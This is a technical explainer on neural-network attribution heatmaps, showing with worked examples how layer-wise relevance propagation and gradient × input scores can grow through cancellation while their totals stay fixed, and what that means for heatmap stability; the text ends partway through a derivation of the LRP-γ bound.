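# Why relevance can grow as it is propagated back through a deep network, and how stable attribution heatmaps are

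## What do attribution heatmaps show, and what does it mean for one to be stable?

Feature attribution methods explain single outputs of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained neural network and one input, such as a photograph, and gives each feature of that input (each pixel, say) a number, called its relevance, for its part in the output. A heatmap, or attribution map, shows these relevances as colours arranged in the shape of the input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual colouring, in which red marks features that contribute positively to the output and blue marks features that suppress it.

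People use heatmaps to check what a model relies on. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a comparison of two image classifiers that recognised horses about equally well. Heatmaps showed that one used the outline of the horse, while the other relied mostly on a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures. This kind of check works only if the heatmap reflects the model and not an accident of the calculation, and there are two known reasons to doubt that it does. First, many methods compute relevance by passing a signal backwards through the network, layer by layer, and the signal's positive and negative parts can grow very large while their sum stays fixed. Second, a heatmap can change a great deal when the picture hardly changes. The literature uses "stability" for both problems and for a couple of others.

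### The network and its slope

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes the activations of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

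$$a_k = \max(0, z_k), \qquad z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ is the weight on the connection from $j$ to $k$, and $b_k$ is the bias of neuron $k$. The product $a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. At the bottom of the network, the activations are the input features $x_i$.

A classifier has one output neuron per class, and that neuron's raw score is the class's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Explanations usually start from the logit, written $f(x)$ below.

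The gradient of $f$ is the list of its slopes $\partial f/\partial x_i$, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when feature $i$ increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region of input space and can jump at the border between regions.

The slope of a model's output with respect to an input differs from that input's share of the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10 whatever the person invests. If the person puts 1,000 into the first investment and 50 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the final capital and the second only 500, despite its much steeper slope. Montavon and colleagues make the same distinction for images. The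 gradient shows what would make an image more or less a car, while an explanation of the output has to show what makes it a car.

### Three ways to compute relevance

The simplest fix is to do for a network what the investment example does for a linear model, and multiply each slope by the value of the feature. This is gradient × input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a ReLU network without biases, these scores add up exactly to the logit. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the network is linear along the line from the zero input to $x$, and multiplying slope by distance gives the full output. As the derivation by Montavon and colleagues shows, $f$ need not be linear for the scores to add up, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that it must be.

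Gradient × input has a blind spot wherever the function has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the function climbs from 0 to 1, and beyond that it is flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the only feature there is gets no relevance for an output of 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

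$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct relevance of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

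The baseline represents the absence of the features, and for images it is commonly a black picture. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, as Sarpong and Commey show with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 from the baseline (1, 0). Both results are correct because each compares the point with a different baseline.

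Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, goes about it differently. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output, where the relevance is the value of $f(x)$, and hand relevance down one layer at a time. Under their basic rule, which the later literature calls LRP-0, each neuron $k$ splits its relevance $R_k$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

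$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

Suppose a linear neuron has no bias and two inputs. The first has activation 1.5 and weight 2, so it contributes 3. The second has activation 0.5 and weight 2, so it contributes 1. The sum $z_k$ is 4, so the inputs' shares are 3/4 and 1/4. If the neuron has a relevance of 8, 6 goes to the first input and 2 to the second. A lower neuron that feeds several upper neurons adds up the relevance it receives from each of them.

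With a bias of 1, the sum becomes 5, the two shares fall to 60% and 20%, and the bias absorbs the remaining 20%. Bach and colleagues also pointed out the more serious problem that the shares have no upper limit when $z_k$ is close to zero, which can happen when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. They proposed variants of the rule to limit this effect.

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 and gradient × input return the same numbers. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless places LRP and gradient × input in separate families, the first for how the output is shared among the inputs and the second for how the output would respond to a small perturbation. To see why the numbers match, suppose the relevance of an active neuron equals its activation times its slope, $R_k = a_k g_k$, where $g_k$ is the derivative of the logit with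 respect to $a_k$. This holds at the output, where the slope is 1. An active ReLU has $a_k = z_k$, so the rule passes down $(a_j w_{jk}/z_k)\, z_k g_k = a_j w_{jk} g_k$. By the chain rule, summing over the active neurons $k$ gives $a_j$ times the slope with respect to $a_j$, and the argument repeats one layer further down. Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence for LRP-ε, a variant with a small stabilising constant in the denominator, when that constant is negligible. Any problem with the gradients of a ReLU network therefore also affects its LRP-0 heatmaps.

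### What the scores add up to

Splitting relevance into shares that sum to one has a consequence for whole layers:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_i R_i$$

Conservation means that the signed relevances in each layer add up to the output being explained. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current that enters at one end comes out at the other and balances at every junction. In real networks conservation is usually approximate, because biases absorb some of the relevance.

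Completeness is the corresponding property of a whole method. A method is complete if the scores of the input features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs at the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$. Integrated gradients is complete by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it does not need to assign relevance to hidden layers. A method that conserves relevance in every layer is complete in the sense that its input scores sum to $f(x)$.

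Neither property does much to ensure that the individual scores are sensible. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately bad rule that divides the output in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignores the sign. If two contributions of 3 and −1 give an output of 2, the rule assigns them 1.5 and 0.5. These scores have the right total, but a feature that lowered the output appears to support it. LRP-0 assigns 3 and −1, which have the same total and the right signs. The sign means the same outside classification. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) interprets positive relevance as pushing the predicted quantity up and negative relevance as pushing it down.

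Because some of the relevance is negative, the absolute relevance (the sum with the signs removed) is 4 here, twice the output, although the signed total has not changed.

### Four meanings of stability

The most familiar meaning is input stability: a small change to the input should produce only a small change in the heatmap. Montavon and colleagues measure the lack of it by searching for the worst case of

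$$\frac{\lVert R(x) - R(\tilde{x})\rVert_1}{\lVert x - \tilde{x}\rVert_2}$$

over pairs of different inputs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$. The numerator adds up the changes in all the scores and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the inputs. If the ratio has a finite upper limit, mathematicians say that the map is Lipschitz continuous.

A heatmap can also change when the input stays the same but the model changes. The initial weights and the order of the data are random, so two training runs on the same data end with different weights. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats variation of attribution maps across training seeds as known, and therefore repeats its analysis with several seeds. Whether such variation is a fault depends on whether the function the network computes has also changed. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two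 networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical heatmaps, however different their weights. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function. Many LRP rules depend on how the network computes the function, so they can fail it. If the function is different, the heatmap should change, and one that stays the same when all the weights are randomised is useless as evidence about the model.

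Bounded growth is a property of the backward pass itself. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025) represent an attribution method as a redistribution matrix, with one row per input feature and one column per output. Each entry is the share of that output's relevance that goes to that feature, so under conservation each column adds up to 1. Multiplying the matrix by a vector of output relevances gives the heatmap. The matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the largest factor by which this multiplication can stretch a vector, and Maess and colleagues call an explanation stable when $\sigma_1$ is low. They reason that a heatmap with a fixed total and a small norm cannot contain large scores that cancel one another, so it will generally be smooth.

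That is a fair rule of thumb, but bounded growth does not by itself imply input stability. A max-pooling unit, common in image networks, outputs the largest of its inputs, and the original LRP policy gives all the relevance to that input. The relevances are then (1.001, 0) at the input (1.001, 1), and (0, 1.001) at (1, 1.001). The output is the same at both points and equals the total absolute relevance, so relevance has not grown, but all of it has moved from one input to the other. The ratio above is about 1,400 for this pair, and it rises without limit for pairs closer to the line $x_1 = x_2$. Montavon and colleagues recommend sharing the relevance in proportion to the activations instead, which gives each input almost exactly half at both points. This policy also passes on exactly as much absolute relevance as it receives, but its heatmap does not jump when the input crosses the line.

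Growth still matters for input stability because a heatmap with larger scores can change by larger amounts. Scores of 100 and −99, for example, can change much more than scores of 0.6 and 0.4, even though both pairs sum to 1.

The remaining meaning concerns averages. Some methods compute many heatmaps for slightly altered copies of an input, with random noise or shifted colours, and report the mean. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, ask how many copies it takes for the mean to settle. If a feature's score always lies within a range of width $r$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the mean of

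$$m = \frac{r^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

independent maps is within $t$ of its long-run value, except with probability at most $\delta$. With $r = 1$, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to 185 maps. With $r = 10$ it comes to more than 18,000. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for every method, so the practical difference between methods lies in $r$, and relevance that grows on its way down can make $r$ large. A mean that settles quickly may still be the mean of maps that disagree with one another, and it may settle on something misleading.

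### Faithfulness, target sensitivity and the constant map

A heatmap is faithful to the extent that its scores match the features' effects on the model's output. Samek, Arras and colleagues conclude in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that if an explanation is faithful, disturbing the features with high relevance should damage the prediction.

Pixel-flipping turns this into a test. The tester records the network's output, removes the feature with the highest relevance (for instance, by painting it black), and records the output again, repeating the last two steps until no features are left. The tester then plots the outputs against the number of features removed. A steep early drop, and hence a small area under the curve, suggests the heatmap is good.

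Bach and colleagues ran the first version on handwritten digits, using 983 fours and 1,011 threes. Pixel values lay between −1 and 1, so they removed a pixel by reversing its sign. When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, the score for the correct digit fell sharply, and many of the early flips turned threes into eights. The score declined very slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero.

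The test uses only the order of the relevance scores, not their size, so multiplying every score in a heatmap by a thousand doesn't change the result. It also creates pictures full of black patches, which are unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may drop for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an artefact of the altered images, so they turned to axioms such as completeness.

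Target sensitivity is how much the heatmap changes when a different output is explained. If a photograph contains a dog and a bicycle, the heatmap for "dog" should differ from the heatmap for "bicycle". This requires the redistribution matrix to have singular values besides the largest that are well above zero. Maess and colleagues note that if all the others vanish, the heatmaps for any two outputs differ only in strength.

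Their example of this failure is a method that ignores the network's workings and gives each of the $d$ features an equal share, $1/d$, of the output. It conserves relevance, never amplifies it, and responds to a small change in the input only as much as the output does. No conserving method can do better on the spectral measure. A short calculation in Binder and colleagues implies that $\sigma_1$ is at least $\sqrt{h/d}$ for every conserving redistribution matrix with $h$ outputs, and the constant map reaches that minimum. For 1,000 classes and 224 × 224 pixels, with one score per pixel, the minimum is about 0.14. But the map is equally grey for the dog and the bicycle, and because all its scores are tied, it gives pixel-flipping no order in which to remove pixels.

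## How can relevance grow when its total stays the same?

Conservation fixes the signed sum of a layer's relevances but doesn't limit the individual scores. Suppose a ReLU neuron without a bias has two inputs, which contribute +10 and −9, so its output is 1. LRP-0 gives each input a share of the neuron's relevance equal to the input's contribution divided by that output. If the neuron's relevance is 1, its inputs get relevances of 10 and −9. These still add up to 1, as conservation requires, but the total absolute relevance has risen from 1 to 19.

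The word "share" is slightly misleading, because a share here can be 1,000% or −900%. Binder and colleagues compare the redistribution matrix to the stochastic matrices of probability theory, whose columns also sum to 1. A stochastic matrix has no negative entries, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The redistribution matrix can have negative entries, so a positive entry can be much larger than 1 if negative entries in the same column bring the sum back to 1.

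### Cancellation at one neuron

Let $p$ be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and $n$ the sum of its negative ones. Without a bias, an active ReLU neuron has the output $z = p - |n|$, which is greater than zero. The positive shares add up to $p/z$ and the negative shares to $-|n|/z$. Removing the signs and adding gives the neuron's amplification factor:

$$\frac{p + |n|}{p - |n|} = \frac{1 + c}{1 - c} = 1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c}, \qquad c = \frac{|n|}{p}$$

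The middle step divides top and bottom by $p$. Maess and colleagues derive this expression by setting γ to zero in a formula for LRP-γ. The cancellation ratio $c$ lies between 0 (no negative contributions) and 1 (complete cancellation, which would switch the neuron off).

| Cancellation ratio $c$ | Example contributions | Output | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | +10, −5 | 5 | 3 |
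| 0.9 | +10, −9 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.99 | +10, −9.9 | 0.1 | 199 |

When $c$ is close to 1, halving $1 - c$ roughly doubles the factor. The factor doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the scale of their contributions. A thousand small contributions that sum to +10 and −9 give the same factor of 19 as two large ones, and so do contributions of +0.010 and −0.009, although their output is only 0.001. A neuron whose only contribution is +0.001 has the same output but a factor of 1, so a small output does not by itself make relevance grow.

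For a whole layer, Maess and colleagues take the largest factor among the active neurons. This worst case occurs only if all the relevance entering the layer is on the neuron with the most cancellation. In general, the layer's factor is at most the average of its neurons' factors, weighted by each neuron's absolute relevance.

### What biases add and take away

A bias can make even the signed total grow. Take a neuron whose contributions sum to 3 and whose bias is −2, so that its output is 1. LRP-0 still divides by the output, and the inputs together receive three times the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues give the general expression:

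$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k\left(1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k}\right)$$

The left side is the relevance that neuron $k$ passes to all its inputs, and $z_k$ includes the bias $b_k$. In the example the bracket is 1 − (−2)/1 = 3. Relevance can grow this way even when no input contributes negatively. The total is conserved if one counts the bias as an extra input with a relevance of −2, but a heatmap has no pixel for the bias. Bach and colleagues mention that one can spread the bias's relevance over the real inputs if exact conservation matters.

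A positive bias absorbs relevance instead, which reduces the growth caused by cancellation. Adding a bias of 1 to the neuron with contributions +10 and −9 doubles its output to 2 and halves its factor to 9.5. A large enough positive bias can also reverse the sign of the total relevance passed to the inputs. If the contributions sum to −1 and the bias is 3, the neuron is active with an output of 2, and its inputs together receive −½ of its relevance.

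Absorption is easy to find in practice. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) present an R package that computes LRP and related attributions. In one demonstration, they use it to explain a network that judges whether a skin lesion is malignant, based on a photograph and patient data. The relevances did not add up to the predictions, and they say the network's bias terms caused the gap.

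A single neuron with a bias can also have a very large amplification factor while its input gets a moderate score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) considers a ReLU with one input $x$, a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. When $x$ is below 10, the neuron is off and gradient × input gives $x$ a score of zero. When $x$ is just above 10, the method gives a score of just over 10 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. At $x = 10.001$ the output is 0.001, so the amplification factor (the score of $x$ divided by the output) is 10,001. The factor grows without limit as $x$ approaches 10 from above, but the score stays close to 10.

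### Why the small denominator cancels

Bach and colleagues warned that the shares in LRP-0 are unbounded when the sum in the denominator is small, and Sarpong and Commey still label the rule "Numerically unstable near zero" in their 2026 taxonomy. The warning is correct for the shares, but in a ReLU network explained from the logit it does not apply to the relevances, because a neuron's relevance shrinks in step with its output.

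This follows because LRP-0 equals gradient × input. An active neuron's relevance is its activation times its slope. To split that relevance among the neuron's inputs, LRP-0 divides by the sum of their contributions and the bias. That sum is the same activation, so the activation cancels, however small it is. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) follow relevance through two layers and find that the activation between them cancels, leaving only the product of the two weights.

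Each additional layer adds one weight to the product and cancels one more activation. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to either the relevance or the gradient, since its activation and its slope are both zero. Max-pooling doesn't change the comparison if the largest input receives all the relevance, because that input also receives all the gradient. A feature's LRP-0 relevance is therefore its value multiplied by a sum over all paths of active neurons from that feature to the logit, where each path contributes the product of its weights.

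If the contributions change from +10 and −9 to +10 and −9.99, the output falls from 1 to 0.01, and the shares grow from 10 and −9 to 1,000 and −999. If the logit has a slope of 1 with respect to this neuron, the neuron's relevance also falls to 0.01, so the inputs receive 10 and −9.99. The amplification factor rises from 19 to 1,999, but the scores hardly change because the output cancels when the relevance is multiplied by the shares. Rounding error in the output cancels too, so it does little harm as long as the program uses the same stored value to compute both the relevance and the shares.

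Ordinary backpropagation computes gradient × input without dividing by any activation, and the result is exactly what LRP-ε approaches as its stabiliser shrinks to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend gradient × input as a way to avoid the instability. Because it gives the same heatmap as LRP-0 without the division, the division cannot be the source of the large scores. The growth comes from large positive and negative contributions that were already present in the forward pass. They cancelled inside the neuron's sum there, but the backward pass lists them separately.

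Neurons with almost no output still account for some of the growth. The neuron with contributions of +10 and −9.99 and a slope of 1 adds only 0.01 to the logit but passes down an absolute relevance of 19.99. A neuron with contributions of +10 and −2 and the same slope adds 8 to the logit and passes down 12. A neuron that hardly affects the output can therefore add more colour to the heatmap than one that has a large effect.

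### When division does cause a blow-up

The argument above depends on the ratio $R_k/z_k$ staying bounded as $z_k$ approaches zero. This condition can fail in several ways, some of which are easy to cause by accident.

Relevance can become very large when propagation starts from a probability instead of a logit. A sigmoid function turns a logit into a probability between 0 and 1, and it returns 0.5 when the logit is zero. Suppose contributions of +1.00 and −0.99 give a logit of 0.01, and therefore a probability of about 0.5025. Explaining the probability with LRP-0 as if it were the neuron's sum gives relevances of about 50 and −50, and these grow without limit as the logit approaches zero. Explaining the logit gives 1.00 and −0.99. Shrikumar and colleagues noted this problem in their 2016 paper and computed the scores from the linear sum before the final nonlinearity.

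The same mistake can reverse signs. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, describe a neuron with contributions of −3, 2, 1 and −1, which sum to −1. The LRP-0 shares are 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the input that lowers the sum most seems to support it most. They regard this as a defect of the rule, but it is one only if the shares are read by themselves or multiplied by a relevance of the wrong sign. If the neuron is a linear output, its relevance is −1, and multiplying the shares by −1 restores the original contributions. If it is a hidden ReLU, it outputs zero for a negative sum and has no relevance to pass on. But a sigmoid output turns −1 into about +0.27, and using that as the starting relevance gives all four inputs the wrong sign.

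Their replacement divides by the sum of the contributions' absolute values, which is 7 here. The shares become −0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and −0.14. These shares can never amplify relevance, because their absolute values add up to 1, but they no longer conserve it, because their signed sum is −1/7 instead of 1.

The choice of nonlinearity inside the network matters for the same reason. Ancona and colleagues point out that for ReLU and for tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through the origin, the ratio of a neuron's output to its sum is the average slope of the function between zero and that sum. This average never exceeds 1 for either function, so LRP-0 doesn't blow up when the sum is small. With tanh, LRP-0 no longer equals gradient × input, because an average slope generally differs from the slope at one point. But a hidden sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 when its sum is zero, so the magnitude of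 the ratio grows without limit as the sum approaches zero.

### Two diagnoses put to the test

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame the poor heatmaps of LRP-0 mainly on small denominators. They argue that when a neuron's sum is close to zero, the contributions of its inputs can become huge although its output is tiny. They trained a network with three dense layers on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds and reached 91% accuracy on validation images, but judged that the pixels to which LRP-0 gave the highest relevance were not very relevant to the digit. The results for VGG16, a much deeper network for photographs, also disappointed them.

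Without biases, a small denominator cannot make relevance grow in the way Nyiri and Gibaru describe. The neuron's output is then the same small number as the denominator, so the two cancel, and each input's contribution is its weight times its activation. With biases, the result depends on how the rule is written. Bach and colleagues include the bias in the denominator, while Nyiri and Gibaru's version of LRP-0 leaves it out of the denominator but keeps it in the activation that the rule distributes. For example, if the contributions are +1.00 and −0.99 and the bias is 2, the output is 2.01. Nyiri and Gibaru's formula divides by 0.01 and gives the inputs 201 and −198.99. The original rule divides by 2.01 and gives them 1.00 and −0.99, with the remaining 2 going to the bias. So the small-denominator problem is real for the formula as Nyiri and Gibaru state it, and it results from making the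 inputs' relevances sum exactly to the output.

Their heatmaps cannot show which mechanism was at work, because ordinary cancellation also produces strong scores in unhelpful places. A comparison with gradient × input would distinguish the two mechanisms, because only errors caused by the division would disappear. The performance of their own rule does not settle the question either, because that rule would also reduce the effects of ordinary cancellation. It multiplies each contribution by the upper neuron's relevance without dividing by that neuron's sum. The activation then no longer cancels, and each path counts in proportion to the activations along it, so neurons with activations near zero pass on almost nothing. In one of their tests on digits, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels and blacked out the others. All the rules they compared, including LRP-0, quickly passed 95% accuracy,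 which is hard to reconcile with a heatmap ruined by arithmetic.

Koenen and Wright repeat the familiar claim that LRP-0 is numerically unstable when a neuron's sum vanishes. But they also state that LRP-0 equals gradient × input in a network with only ReLU activations, so vanishing sums cause no instability there. Their software tests are consistent with this. They built 1,600 shallow, untrained networks with ReLU or tanh activations and compared their package's scores with those of other packages. For LRP-0, the differences from two of the packages were far below one millionth. A third package deviated more in a few cases, almost all of which they trace to tanh neurons whose output had levelled off. Packages stabilise their denominators differently, so they would probably disagree far more often if near-zero sums routinely made scores blow up. The tests have little bearing on very deep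 networks, though, because they used only shallow ones.

The second claim is that large positive and negative contributions can cancel in a neuron's sum and leave magnified values in the layer below. In a very deep network, these may accumulate until they reach the limits of floating-point numbers. The paper adds that the stabiliser in LRP-ε does not rule this out. This is the growth from cancellation derived above, and it does not require a denominator near zero, because a ratio $c$ of 0.9 is enough whatever the size of the sum. How large the growth becomes depends on how the factors of successive layers multiply.

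### Mixing rules

Practitioners often use different LRP rules in different layers. This can bring back the small denominator when a rule in an upper layer assigns substantial relevance to a barely active neuron and LRP-0 then distributes that relevance.

LRP-αβ can make individual relevance scores grow while their total stays the same. It normalises positive and negative contributions separately. With the common setting α = 2, β = 1, it distributes twice the neuron's relevance among the positive contributions and minus once that relevance among the negative ones. Suppose a logit of 4.999 has one hidden neuron contributing +5 and another contributing −0.001. The second neuron is the only negative contributor, so it receives the whole negative part, −4.999, however small its contribution. Suppose its activation is 0.001 because its own inputs contribute +1.000 and −0.999. LRP-0 in the layer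 below then multiplies −4.999 by shares of 1,000 and −999, so those inputs receive −4,999 and about +4,994. With LRP-0 in both layers, the neuron would receive −0.001 and its inputs −1.000 and +0.999. If the neuron's activation were ten times smaller, with its inputs still contributing about +1 and −1, the inputs' scores would be about ten times larger under the combined rules but almost unchanged with LRP-0 in both layers.

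The order of the rules matters. With LRP-0 at the top and LRP-αβ below, the small denominator is harmless because the shares under LRP-αβ never exceed α or β in size. LRP-γ above LRP-0 is also safe in this respect if there are no biases. The LRP-γ denominator for an active neuron is never smaller than the neuron's sum, so the relevance passed to a lower neuron still shrinks in proportion to that lower neuron's activation.

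### When opposing relevance recombines

Growth in one layer may not reach the heatmap. For example, a network might have a single input $x = 1$ and two hidden neurons, with activations $10x$ and $9x$. The logit is the first activation minus the second, which equals $x$. The hidden neurons have relevances of +10 and −9. Both pass all their relevance to the input, which receives 10 − 9 = 1. The total absolute relevance goes from 1 at the output to 19 in the hidden layer and back to 1 at the input.

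If each hidden neuron instead has its own input, with both inputs equal to 1, the logit is $10x_1 - 9x_2$. The hidden relevances are the same as before, but each now passes to a different input, so the inputs receive +10 and −9. These large scores describe the function accurately, since setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the logit by 10 and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 9.

In the path formula, opposing paths cancel only if they start from the same feature, because the formula sums each feature's path weights before multiplying by the feature's value. Most cases lie between full cancellation and none. Suppose the first hidden neuron receives 6 from pixel A and 4 from pixel B, while the second receives 6 from A and 3 from B. Pixel A then gets 6 − 6 = 0 and pixel B gets 4 − 3 = 1, so all the growth has disappeared. If the second neuron had received its 9 from B alone, A would score 6 and B would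 score −5, for a total absolute relevance of 11.

Under exact conservation, recombination can reduce the absolute relevance to the size of the signed total, but no further. Because recombination can cancel relevance, the amplification factors of single neurons give only an upper limit for the heatmap. A hidden layer with very large absolute relevance may still produce a heatmap with low absolute relevance if its opposing neurons depend on the same pixels in similar proportions.

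Some recombination happens after the backward pass, when the scores are drawn as a heatmap. A colour image has three values per pixel, and Shrikumar and colleagues added their three scores to get one per pixel in their 2016 figures. A pixel with +10 for red, −9 for green and 0 for blue then appears as a faint +1. Nyiri and Gibaru ranked the values of the three channels individually in their test on photographs of cats and dogs, so opposite scores within a pixel don't cancel.

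Summing relevance over larger regions hides more cancellation. In one of Koenen and Wright's skin-lesion cases, the network gave a 47% probability of malignancy to a malignant lesion on a 90-year-old woman. The regular upper part of the lesion had negative relevance, while the notched lower part had some positive relevance. They observe that the image's relevances seem to cancel one another, which leaves the patient data, above all her age, with the strongest contribution. Only the pixel-level heatmap shows that the photograph's total is small because its two halves have opposite effects.

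## How fast can the growth compound with depth?

A neuron with a cancellation ratio of 0.9 turns an absolute relevance of 1 into 19. In a deep network, its inputs are usually neurons whose inputs also partly cancel, so absolute relevance can grow again in every layer below. LRP preserves only the signed total from layer to layer. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) contrasts LRP with gradient methods, whose scores may shrink or explode with depth, because LRP preserves relevance. But in a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient × input, so if one explodes, the other does too.

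### Propagation as a product of matrices

Each layer has its own redistribution matrix $M$, with one row per neuron in the lower layer and one column per neuron in the upper layer. Multiplying by this matrix passes relevance down through the layer, so for a network with $L$ layers

$$R_{\text{input}} = M^{(1)} M^{(2)} \cdots M^{(L)} R_{\text{output}}$$

The matrix on the right belongs to the top layer and acts first. The entries depend on the activations, so each network input has its own product. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, wrote LRP and several related methods in this form, and Maess et al. and Binder et al. both derive their bounds from it. The gradient is a similar product, with weights in place of shares.

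The L1 operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can increase the sum of a vector's absolute values. To compute it, remove the signs and take the largest column sum:

$$\lVert M\rVert_1 = \max_k \sum_j |M_{jk}|$$

Column $k$ lists the shares that neuron $k$ gives to its inputs, so its absolute sum is that neuron's amplification factor, and the norm is the largest factor in the layer. No layer can exceed its own norm, so for the whole network

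$$\lVert M^{(1)} \cdots M^{(L)}\rVert_1 \le \prod_{l=1}^{L} \lVert M^{(l)}\rVert_1$$

The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is the largest factor by which the Euclidean length of the relevance vector can grow, and the same inequality holds for it. Unlike the L1 norm, which responds only to growth in the total absolute relevance, $\sigma_1$ also responds to how concentrated the relevance is. If a neuron splits a relevance of 1 equally among 100 inputs, the total absolute relevance stays at 1 but the length falls to 0.1. If 100 neurons with a relevance of 0.1 each pass everything to a single input, the total stays at 10 but the length rises from 1 to 10.

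### A network that reaches the bound

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

$$y_1 = \max(0,\,10x_1 - 9x_2),\quad y_2 = \max(0,\,10x_2 - 9x_1),\quad f = 10y_1 - 9y_2$$

At $x = (1, 1)$ both hidden neurons output 1, and so does the network. LRP-0 gives the hidden neurons relevances of 10 and −9. The lower layer then multiplies these by its redistribution matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & -9 \\ -9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ -9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 181 \\ -180 \end{pmatrix}$$

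The scores still add up to 1, but the absolute relevance is 361. Every neuron in the network has an amplification factor of 19, and 19² is 361, so the growth is as large as the bound allows. It reaches the bound because the contributions to each input have the same sign and don't cancel. The first input receives 10 × 10 = 100 through $y_1$ and (−9) × (−9) = 81 through $y_2$, while the second receives −90 through each.

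Conservation does not prevent this growth. The hidden relevances are the sum of two parts, ½ × (1, 1) and 9½ × (1, −1). The matrix leaves the first part, which sums to the conserved total of 1, unchanged and multiplies the second by 19. Since the second part sums to zero, it can grow to any size without affecting the total.

The hidden layer maps (1, 1) to itself, so the output stays 1 however many copies are stacked. With 16 layers in all, the absolute relevance is 19¹⁶, or about 2.9 × 10²⁰. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so a computer could no longer recover the output by adding up the scores.

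The two-layer scores are large, but they match the network's slopes near (1, 1), where the function is $181x_1 - 180x_2$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 from that point raises the output from 1 to 2.81. This formula holds only while both hidden neurons are active, which for $x_2 = 1$ means $x_1$ between 0.9 and about 1.11. Setting $x_1$ to zero goes outside that range and lowers the output by 91, about half the score of 181.

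The amplification factors alone don't determine how much relevance grows. If both hidden neurons compute $10x_1 - 9x_2$, every factor is still 19 and the bound is still 361. But the hidden neurons' relevances of 10 and −9 are now passed back to the same inputs, where their contributions partly cancel. The input scores are 10 and −9, so the second layer causes no further growth.

### The bound for LRP-γ

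LRP-γ multiplies every positive contribution by $1 + \gamma$ before it computes the shares. Maess and colleagues use this to derive a bound for a network of ReLU neurons. With $p$ and $|n|$ again standing for the sizes of a neuron's positive and negative sums, the positive shares add up to $(1+\gamma)p$ divided by $(1+\gamma)p - |n|$, and the negative shares to $-|n|$ divided by the same number. Removing the signs gives

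$$\frac{(1+\gamma)p + |n|}{(1+\gamma)p - |n|} = 1 + \frac{2|n|}{(1+\gamma)p - |n|} = 1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

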